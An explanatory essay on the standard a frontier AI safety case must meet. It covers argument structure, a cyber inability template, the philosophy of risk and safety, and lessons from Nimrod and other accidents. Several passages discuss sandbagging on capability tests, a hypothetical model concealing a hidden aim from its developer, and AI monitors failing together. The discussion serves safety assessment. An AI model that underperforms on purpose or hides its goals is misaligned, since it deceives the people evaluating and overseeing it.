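# What standard a safety case must meet to show an AI system is safe

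## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and weapons, usually before a major decision such as whether to build the system or put it into service. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The format is fairly settled, but there is no settled standard for how good the argument has to be before anyone should act on it.

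The usual definition comes from British defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires its contractors to supply a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular application and environment. The ministry's current guidance for its project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps the same wording. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) adopted this wording for AI in August 2024.

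The three adjectives describe different requirements. The glossary in the 2007 standard does not define any of them, but on a natural reading, a case is compelling if it persuades its readers to accept the conclusion, comprehensible if they can follow it, and valid if the conclusion follows from evidence that is true and relevant, whatever anyone thinks of it. A case can easily meet one requirement and fail another. A case of several thousand pages may be too long to follow however good its reasoning, and a fluent report of a badly designed experiment may well compel a reader without being valid.

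The definition also ties the case to a setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scope and lists it as one of four components, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. In the paper's sketch of a case for a chatbot-style model, the scope covers who can reach the model, what monitoring surrounds it and when the case expires. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for further training using up to a tenth of the original computation, and must write a new case once either allowance runs out. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers should presume the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough, because the case has to explain why following them leaves the risk acceptable.

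### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Claims near the top of a safety case tend to be too broad for any single test to establish. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that an AI system cannot make cyberattackers more effective. Claims near the bottom are narrow enough to check, for instance that the system scored no higher than a junior security professional on a named set of tasks. Evidence is whatever supports those narrow claims, such as test results, expert opinion, mathematical proofs, development logs or independent reviews.

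Arguments connect the levels, and Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two kinds of step. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into parts, as when a developer lists the main ways a system could add to cyber risk and argues that each is acceptable. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar and easier to measure, as when a developer argues that a system is poor at finding software vulnerabilities because it fails a test of that skill. Either step can fail if the list is incomplete or the test doesn't resemble the real task. Goemans and colleagues therefore attach a side-claim to each step, stating that the list is complete or the test is representative. The side-claim needs its own support unless the author leaves it as an open assumption.

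Most authors draw a safety case as a tree. The top-level claim, which is the conclusion the case must establish, sits at the top. Lines run down from it through the arguments to the subclaims, and the evidence is at the bottom. Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation (CAE) uses only those three elements. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, is the most common notation, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). It has six kinds of element: goals (the claims), strategies (the arguments), solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications. A reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the specific box or line they doubt, which is hard to do in a long prose document. The diagram is optional, though. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns project teams against treating a case as inferior because it presents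 its argument another way.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires operators of nuclear plants to hold a licence. The current licence conditions, applied by the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, require an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Safety standards in other hazardous industries were often prescriptive codes, and a company could satisfy every design rule without asking what else might go wrong. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the accidents that prompted a rethink, including the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. The method spread to oil and gas, rail, defence, aviation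 and, later, self-driving cars. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does. It moved into frontier AI within months. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework in March 2024, AISI announced a research programme in August, and Buhl and colleagues made the governance argument in October. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written some version of the idea into their plans for more capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases now also appear in international research agendas, including the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report.

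### Four families of argument

What an AI safety case argues depends on what the system can do. Clymer and colleagues sort the possibilities into four families:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it.
- A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the measures that surround it, such as monitoring or limits on internet access.
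- A trustworthiness argument grants that the system could do great harm and holds that it will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to consider at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. A safety case can also combine these families. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out, for instance, that a developer that relies on safeguards to stop misuse still has to argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm deliberately.

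### A worked example: the cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues chose inability for their template because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments. The template outlines a safety case for a hypothetical system, which a developer would fill in with real results. Its top-level claim, as reproduced in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Someone else has to decide what counts as unacceptable. In a full safety case, this claim would be one branch among several, alongside claims about risks such as biological weapons or loss of human control. The developer would also have to show that risks acceptable individually remain acceptable when added together.

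Two subclaims support the top-level claim. The first is that the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting and with no safeguards in place. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues treat this split as complete by definition, since conventional and novel are opposites, and offer no evidence for it. But their glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses well understood and currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have described in print but no attacker has yet used seems to fit neither definition. This gap can be fixed, and it is the kind that a side-claim is meant to expose.

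Producing evidence for the subclaim about conventional attacks takes several steps. The developer begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one in which a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure such as power or water supply. Uplift here means that the system raises this person to the level of a higher tier of attacker, starting with a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. Risk modelling by outside experts, or their check of the developer's own, serves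 as evidence that the selection is sound. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that measuring uplift in tiers misses an attacker who gains no skill but can now attack a thousand targets instead of ten.

Nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so the developer next picks proxy tasks. Here they are two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and the other tests exploiting them, and each has a threshold score. These proxies are valid only if a score below the threshold means that the non-expert gains no dangerous help. To support this assumption, the developer can ask experts, or can run experiments in which people from each tier attempt the exercises with only internet search to help them, so that the scores correspond to known levels of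 human skill. But volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and a company eager to release a product has a reason to prefer tasks that its model does badly on.

The developer then presents the test results, with an independent review to catch errors in running or interpreting the tests. It must also show that low scores reflect the system's full abilities, which testers try to draw out through a process called elicitation. Scores might be low because the testers put too little effort into prompts, software tools and extra training, or because the system deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer can offer records of the elicitation work and transcripts of individual runs as evidence that the testers made enough effort. It can address both possibilities with the results of fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further on worked examples of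 success and see whether its scores jump. Some doubt remains because a well-resourced state might have better training examples than the testers, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds conservatively.

For the subclaim about novel attacks, the developer offers a different kind of evidence. It shows that it monitors how people use the system and how the wider threat is changing, that it has a protocol for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and that it has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. This evidence bears on whether the developer would notice a novel attack and react, but not directly on whether the system could produce one. Goemans and colleagues have a good reason for using it, since nobody can write a test for a kind of attack nobody has imagined. Still, the subclaim is that there is no risk, and the evidence supports only the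 weaker claim that the developer could contain the damage. Goemans and colleagues themselves record two doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. Harm might spread faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. If a model's weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw it at all.

AISI considered the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It advised that confidence in the argument should fall as test scores approach the thresholds, because small errors in the tasks, the thresholds or the elicitation begin to matter.

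### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a decision. In British defence, different people fill these roles. A contractor writes the case, and an independent safety auditor checks it if the ministry appoints one. A "Duty Holder", a ministry official with specific responsibilities for the system's safety, then makes the decision. Under ASEMS, a safety case can legitimately conclude that the equipment is "not safe enough", and the Duty Holder still decides whether to use it.

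ASEMS distinguishes between agreeing, endorsing and authorising a report. A signatory who agrees a report accepts that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. One who endorses it asserts that it meets policy and good practice, and one who authorises it allows its release and accepts responsibility. Under these definitions, no signatory declares that the system is safe. The separation of roles is also weaker in AI than in defence, at least where developers regulate themselves, because a company can write its own safety case, have its own staff review it and make the decision itself.

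A safety case could therefore be judged by one of three standards. It might be good enough when the people who wrote it are convinced by it, when it meets the regulator's requirements, or only when the system is in fact safe, meaning that its real risk of harm in use is acceptable whatever anyone believes or has documented. The ministry's definition of "safe" draws on more than one of these standards. It requires someone to have "demonstrated" that the risk has been reduced to a tolerable level, and it requires the system to meet the relevant prescriptive requirements, so a harmless machine that nobody has assessed would not qualify.

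A safety case built on the cyber template could convince the developer and satisfy a regulator even though the system is unsafe. Suppose a developer completes the template in good faith, the model scores well below every threshold, and the safety team believes the result. A regulator finds each required document in place. A month after release, attackers find a way of prompting the model that the testers never tried, and data analysts begin breaking into water companies. The model already had this weakness when the company released it, so the system was unsafe from the start.

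## What does it mean for an AI system to be safe in fact?

If the model in the water-company example was unsafe from the start, there was a fact about its safety even during the month when nobody knew of a problem. Philosophers of risk and safety engineers disagree about what kind of fact this is, partly because "safe" has two common meanings and "risk" has more than two.

### Absolute and relative safety

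In the absolute sense, a system is safe only if it cannot cause harm. The software safety engineer Nancy Leveson comes close to this when she defines safety as "freedom from accidents or losses" (quoted by Peter Ladkin). In the relative sense, a system is safe if the risk it poses is low enough to accept. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson recognise both senses in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Everyday English favours the relative one. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (2015), Boholm, Möller and Hansson found that people often use the comparative "safer", which would make little sense if safety were all or nothing.

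A general-purpose AI system, like a bridge, is never absolutely safe. The cyber template's top-level claim is relative, so it has no definite meaning until someone decides which losses count and how much risk of them is tolerable.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, frames the first of these decisions as "safe against what?" and illustrates it with bridges. People dive off bridges, drop things on passing ships and commit crimes in the dark corners underneath. Engineers have traditionally taken responsibility for collapses but not for most of these other harms. AI developers have taken on much more responsibility for misuse, and the cyber template covers only misuse. So a developer who calls a model safe after considering only accidents may agree on all the facts with a critic who calls it unsafe because criminals can use it.

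Decisions about tolerable risk tend to take benefits into account, which makes them an awkward basis for calling something safe. A drug that kills one patient in twenty may be an acceptable gamble for people who would otherwise die within months, but few doctors would call it safe. This report's definition of "safe in fact" has this weakness because it relies on the word "acceptable". A developer could use it to call a dangerous system safe because the system will also cure diseases. It would be clearer to say that the system is dangerous but worth the risk, and to let people argue about that. How low the risk must be for a system to count as safe is a separate question.

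Both decisions are value judgements. In *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (2010), Hansson concludes that risk has both objective and subjective components. He rejects both the view that risk is a social construction, which some writers hold because of such value judgements, and the view that physical facts settle everything. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, similarly accepts that describing a risk involves value judgements but argues for keeping objectivity as an ideal. That seems right for AI. People have to decide which losses matter and how much risk they will tolerate, but once they have, whether a particular model stays within the limit is not up to them.

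### Three things called risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by Hansson that he revised in 2022, lists five technical meanings of the word. One is the unwanted event itself and another is its probability. The standard meaning in risk analysis is the expected loss, or probability multiplied by severity, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 500 people is a risk of half a death. For judging whether a system is safe, it helps to draw a different distinction, between three things:

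- What will happen. Either someone will use the model to break into a water company next year, or nobody will.
- The physical chance of it happening, which depends on what the model, its users and its safeguards are really like.
- The probability that the evidence supports, which depends on what people have found out so far.

The encyclopedia gives an example of uncertainty without risk. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain about being poisoned by one, but there is no risk because grass snakes have no poison.

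Now take a model that either does or does not pursue a hidden aim, meaning a goal that it conceals from its developer and would act on if it got the chance. Suppose that without the aim, the chance of the model causing a catastrophe in a year of use is 1 in 100,000, and that with the aim it is 1 in 2. Suppose also that the evidence supports a 5% probability that the model has the aim. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports is then

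0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5%. This may be the right number to use when deciding what to do, but it is not the real risk of any model the developer could have. The real risk is either 50% or 0.001%.

Suppose the developer then runs a test that a model without the aim always passes and a model with the aim passes half the time. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the aim falls from 5% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%, and the estimated probability of catastrophe falls from 2.5% to about 1.3%, but the model is as dangerous as it was before. Retraining the model or cutting off its internet access could have lowered the physical chance of catastrophe, whereas a test protects people only if somebody would have acted on a failure.

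A good record after release does not show that a model was safe. In this example, a model with the hidden aim gets through its first year without a catastrophe half the time, so a year without one gives the developer about as much evidence as the test did. One accident also does not show that a system was unsafe, because low-risk systems sometimes have accidents.

"Safe in fact" refers to the physical chance of harm. This chance is hard to define because it depends on how one describes the situation. A computer program with the same inputs and the same random numbers does the same thing every time. Given a complete enough description of the coming year, including every prompt that every user will type, the chance of harm might be either 0 or 1. To get anything in between, one has to leave some details open and ask how often harm would follow across many years of the same general kind.

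The description of the situation should leave open only what is still unsettled when the decision is made. When a developer decides whether to release a particular model, training has already settled whether that model has a hidden aim. Describing the situation as "releasing some model trained by this method" is therefore too broad, even though it would make 2.5% a real frequency if 5% of such models have a hidden aim. The broader description suits the earlier decision about whether to start training, when it is not yet settled whether the model will have the aim.

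Some philosophers define risk without frequencies. On the modal account, which the encyclopedia illustrates with Duncan Pritchard's work, an event is risky if it happens in possible worlds close to the actual one, meaning situations that differ only slightly from ours. This fits the water-company model fairly well, because the attackers only needed a way of prompting it that the testers had not tried. But the encyclopedia notes that it is far from clear how to measure the distance between possible worlds. A developer would need such a measure to set a limit on risk.

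### Uncertainty about the risk

Möller, Hansson and Peterson argue that safety depends on both how low the risk is and how well people know it. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), concludes that an adequate concept of safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as reducing risk. For example, two models might each have an estimated 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but one estimate comes from years of experience with very similar products and the other from a poll of experts who have never seen anything like the system. On this view, the first model is safer because its risk is better known.

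The main evidence for this view is what engineers do. Hansson imagines a ship shown by probabilistic analysis to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save, so a cost-benefit analysis says to leave them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. The builders of the Titanic divided its hull into sixteen compartments, believed the ship could not sink, and provided lifeboats for about half the people on board. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collect 24 principles from the engineering literature and argue that important aspects of them make more sense if the principles are meant to deal with uncertainty as well as risk. For instance, building a bridge to bear twice its expected load protects people against errors in the theory as well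 as unusually heavy traffic.

The same problem affects calculations of the chance that several safeguards all fail. The encyclopedia describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail, but a single fire could destroy them all. Three AI monitoring systems built on the same underlying model could likewise fail together.

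I don't think the lifeboats show that uncertainty is part of what "safe" means, however.

If the calculations are wrong, the real chance of sinking may be high, and lifeboats would then save lives. So an engineer who cares only about the real risk already has a reason to include lifeboats if she knows that calculations can be wrong.

*Analysing Safety* (Möller 2005) goes further and argues that an objective concept of safety is strictly out of reach, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate. It proposes an "intersubjective" concept that depends on what people can know. Evaluations of AI risk are certainly estimates, since nobody can determine the physical chance of disaster just by inspecting a model. But this limits only what people can claim about safety, and the grass snake was harmless before anyone examined it. If safety depended on the best shared judgement, the water-company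 model would have been safe for a month and then become unsafe without changing.

It is simpler to ask separately how large the risk is and how much confidence the evidence justifies in that answer. The two models with equal estimates may or may not be equally safe in fact, but a developer has better grounds for releasing the first. A single probability can hide this difference. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that people reduce their uncertainty to probabilities, or even to full beliefs, because they cannot handle so many unsettled questions at once. The 5% in the hidden-aim example is a simplification of this kind, and it also depends on whose prior beliefs were used.

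### Does safety need a standard?

David Manheim's blog post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) argues that most talk of safe AI models is confused. Manheim starts from verification and validation, in which engineers check that a product meets its requirements. A metal rod, for example, is rated for a certain load, time and temperature range, and it fails if it bends too far under those conditions. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must and must not do. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, checks for many known failures but not against an agreed standard. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has said what it is safe for, verified that it meets a relevant standard and told people not to use it for anything else.

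One commenter replied using Manheim's own example of a rod, arguing that if a rod meets the safety standard for some part of a car, the car would be just as safe had nobody written the standard. The commenter thought using the rod without a standard would still be unwise, but saw that as a criticism of the person who uses it. The commenter added that meeting a standard guarantees safety only if the standard is reasonable. Another participant asked how anyone could judge whether a standard was good enough if it made no sense to say that an unsafe system had passed it. This is a serious problem for the original version of Manheim's claim, because people improve standards by finding dangerous things that pass them.

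A commenter pointed out that grizzly bears come with no safety standard either, and distinguished between "the fact of the matter and what we know". Manheim agreed and suggested a narrower title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in a particular way if nobody can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. The standard could be informal. When the commenter said that almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth over ten years, Manheim accepted this as a concrete enough idea of failure. Manheim was mainly criticizing people in machine learning who have no account of what might go wrong and say that a model is safe because they have seen no reason to think otherwise.

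The commenters are right that a certificate does not change the rod. Manheim is also right that "safe" tells a listener very little if the speaker cannot say what would count as unsafe, and the rod example supports part of that case, because the commenter had to specify that the rod would be used as a particular part in a car. Whether the rod is safe has no answer until people specify a use and have some idea of what failure would be, but after that the answer depends on the metal.

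Testing still has some value without a formal standard, as another commenter pointed out. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tried to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things and failed, which is at least some evidence that doing so is hard. As with the cyber template, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

### The same model in different settings

Another comment on Manheim's post argued that, leaving aside exotic worries about models with aims of their own, there are no unsafe models, "only unsafe applications of that model". A model with a hidden aim could be dangerous in many settings, but for most harms the comment is close to the truth. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records a consensus among participants that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water may do more harm in the home of someone who needs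 assistance than in a laboratory.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists features of a deployment that affect its risk, including the number of users, how many actions in a row the model can take by itself, whether users can train it further, and how closely the provider monitors its output. The effect of scale is the easiest to calculate. If each use has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing serious harm, a trial with 1,000 uses has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing any, while a product with 10 million uses a day would cause it about once a day on average.

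Tools can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared four sizes of Google's Gemma models as plain models and as agents that could use Wikipedia. On one test of bias, the smallest model refused 94% of the time as a plain model and 37% as an agent. The largest refused 96% of the time as a plain model and 73% as an agent. A refusal rate doesn't measure the risk of harm, but it would still be wrong to use the plain model's rate in a safety case for a product with built-in search.

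There is similar evidence from medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions under different conditions, such as with and without reference material. These conditions explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than model family did. The questions were multiple-choice, and the best reference material came from people who already knew the answers, so the size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain.

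Users matter too, as in the water-company example. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most evaluations test isolated prompts and responses, although safety in practice depends on who uses a system and why.

A system's behaviour may change even if its model and users stay the same. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how stored memories, outside documents and tool outputs can alter a system's behaviour after it has passed a safety evaluation, without changing its weights. A false summary saved in one session can cause errors in later ones, and repeated updates can shift what the system refuses to do. The paper recommends keeping versions of memories as well as models, and re-evaluating behaviour after updates. A safety case therefore has to describe the system's stored memories and the outside information it can access.

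A developer can try to cover many settings with one argument. For example, the cyber template's subclaim about conventional attacks covers any realistic setting without safeguards. Such a broad claim is much harder to support than a claim about one product with known users and monitoring. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has little choice but to make a broad claim, because other people will decide which tools the model gets and whether to keep its safeguards.

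## Is it enough that the argument convinces the people who wrote it?

The simplest standard for a safety case is that its authors did the work honestly and believe its argument. The developer in the water-company example met this standard, and its model was still unsafe. This one failure does not rule the standard out, because any standard that people can apply will sometimes pass an unsafe system. But it raises the question of how closely the authors' belief matches the facts.

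There are good reasons to rely on the people who wrote the argument. A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else does. Its staff have seen the training data, the abandoned tests and the odd transcripts left out of published reports. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety inside the company "see risks before anyone else". All three worked on safety at OpenAI, where Wang helped to lead the safety cases programme, until the company fired them in autumn 2026.

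The final decision on a safety case also has to rest on someone's judgement. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes even the smallest step in a case, from one piece of evidence to the claim it supports, as a human assessment that the evidence is persuasive. A regulator who rejects a developer's case relies on judgement too, usually with less information than the developer has.

Writing a safety case can also change its authors' minds. An engineer who tries and fails to write down why a system is safe learns something useful. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, describing safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

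It is reasonable to require authors to believe their own safety case, because if they don't, nobody else should. Whether their belief is enough depends on how they formed it.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson (2016) argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is safe and interpret ambiguous results as support for that conclusion. If the same engineers set out to show that the system is unsafe, they would look in different places and might interpret the same results differently. Leveson points out that designers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so a second group with the same goal adds little. Leveson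 therefore recommends that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The bias could affect the cyber template. Suppose a team expects its model to score below the threshold on the hacking exercises. If the model scores above it, the team will probably check whether the solutions had leaked into the training data and whether the grading was too generous. If the model scores below it, as expected, the team may not look for a broken software tool or a badly worded prompt that would explain the low score. The final score can then be too low even though every check the team made was reasonable.

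Safety engineers disagree about how much this matters. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's suggestion that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to act as adversaries. Ladkin, in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach them in the same way. It reports no sign of a systematic bias.

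This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks safety cases are worse than the alternatives. It would answer the worry about bias only if the alternatives were free of bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as that engineers write a case only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers have shown that producing a case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

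### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of a safety case that convinced the wrong people is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished eighteen months earlier, which filled a large amount of paper and concluded that the aircraft was safe. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the defence company BAE Systems and the ministry's own Nimrod project team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000 (review findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). Meanwhile, the ministry was going through a major reorganisation and budget cuts.

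The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors and blind to the key dangers, and blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, and that the crew would not have died.

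The review found that these failures stemmed from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved were sure of the conclusion before anyone had written the argument, and the review said that writing the case became more or less a matter of filling in forms. Their confidence was therefore no evidence that the argument was any good.

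Thirty years of flying without a fatal fire was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. Suppose the fleet had a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year (an invented number). It would still have had about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of going 30 years without one, while a perfectly safe fleet would have been certain to. The clean record was therefore less than twice as likely with a perfectly safe fleet as with the dangerous one.

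Besides bias, the review found that many of the ministry's safety cases were too long, obscurely written and preoccupied with minor hazards. It also criticised the routine use of outside consultants, some of whom "may never even have visited or examined the platform type in question" (quoted by Aerossurance). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the cases lacked input from the people who operated the equipment and that auditors checked only the process. These faults are a reason for caution in applying the example to AI, since an AI company's safety team generally knows its model. But the assumption that the Nimrod was safe seems to have come from experience with the aircraft rather than ignorance of it.

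The review also relies partly on hindsight. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had killed the crew, whereas the team that wrote the safety case had to find it among many others. It is hard to be certain that a more careful team would have found it and that the ministry would then have acted. The finding about the prior assumption of safety depends less on hindsight, because it concerns how people did the work.

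The review made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. One was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* quotes Haddon-Cave's reason, which was to remind people that these documents are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". The proposal was a mild version of Leveson's advice. The name did not catch on, and the ministry's guidance still calls them safety cases.

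### Probative blindness

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have avoided some of their mistakes by trying harder. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a problem that also affects people who work hard and mean well. Rae and Alexander call an activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They note that regulators usually assume an activity that demonstrates safety would have revealed any danger, but this assumption is sometimes false.

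One of their four case studies is the battery of the Boeing 787 airliner. In January 2013, a battery caught fire on an aircraft parked in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing in Japan. In both batteries, a short circuit in one cell had spread to the cells next to it. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell. The damage did not spread, and the company concluded from that single documented test that damage to one cell would never spread to others.

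GS Yuasa also scanned every battery for manufacturing defects, such as stray debris, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the defects. Another supplier relied on the nail test in its risk assessment and estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. The two failures happened within the first 52,000 hours. Boeing reviewed the suppliers' analysis and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's, and neither noticed the mistake. This happened in civil aerospace, the field Ladkin had offered as a counterexample.

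The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how people can miss a problem even when a test detects it. In April 2010 the rig's crew needed to know whether the cement sealing a well would hold. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, knowing that a rise afterwards would mean a leak. The pressure rose repeatedly. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe must be squeezing it, which they called a bladder effect, and measured the pressure in a different pipe. It stayed low there, so they declared the seal sound, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people died. Three laboratory tests had earlier found the cement mixture unstable, and staff had blamed the tests.

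Doubts can also get lost as findings pass up an organisation. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, a team of engineers studied the damage from a piece of foam that had struck its wing at launch. Their modelling tool predicted dangerous damage, but they believed the tool exaggerated and judged the damage acceptable, though they were not very confident. Most of that uncertainty had gone by the time their analysis reached the mission's managers, who took it as confirmation of what they already thought.

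Rae and Alexander selected accidents in which beliefs about safety had played a large part, and they took the official reports at face value, so their study can't show how common probative blindness is. They also say its mechanisms are visible only in hindsight, which is a problem for a developer who has to decide whether a system is safe before an accident happens.

### Would the result have been different?

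There is a question that people can ask beforehand, though. If the system were unsafe, would this activity have come out differently?

Bloomfield and Rushby give a way to make this more exact. They say that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, and they suggest comparing two probabilities: the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The ratio of the two shows how much the evidence should change anyone's mind. (The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, used the logarithm of this ratio as a measure of the weight of evidence.)

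For the battery scans, the ratio was about 1, at least for defects the scanners couldn't show. A battery with debris in it passed just as a clean one did, so passing was no evidence that a battery was clean. For the hidden-aim test described earlier, the ratio is 1 to 0.5, or 2, so passing is only weak evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the question to software testing. An engineer needs a way to judge whether each test result is correct, and may offer as evidence that the method worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed, this evidence doesn't show whether the method works for the new parts. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they use an automated grader to judge a model's behaviour. A grader that worked well on last year's model may not work as well on a new one that misbehaves in new ways.

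In the Deepwater Horizon tests, the pressure did behave differently when the seal was bad, so we also need to ask whether anyone would have accepted a bad result. Suppose a test that safe systems always pass catches 90% of unsafe ones. Unsafe systems then pass 10% of the time, so a safe system is 10 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the team explains away two out of every three bad results, only 30% of unsafe systems have a recorded failure, and the other 70% count as passing. A safe system is then only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass is weak evidence of safety even though the test itself hasn't changed.

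A team can protect itself to some extent by writing down in advance which results will count as a failure and what it will do if it gets one. It can also check its methods against a known problem. GS Yuasa could have put debris into a battery and run it through the scanner. An AI developer can train a model to conceal an aim and see whether colleagues who don't know about the aim can find it. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so success is encouraging but not conclusive. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses the planted flaw will probably miss others like it.

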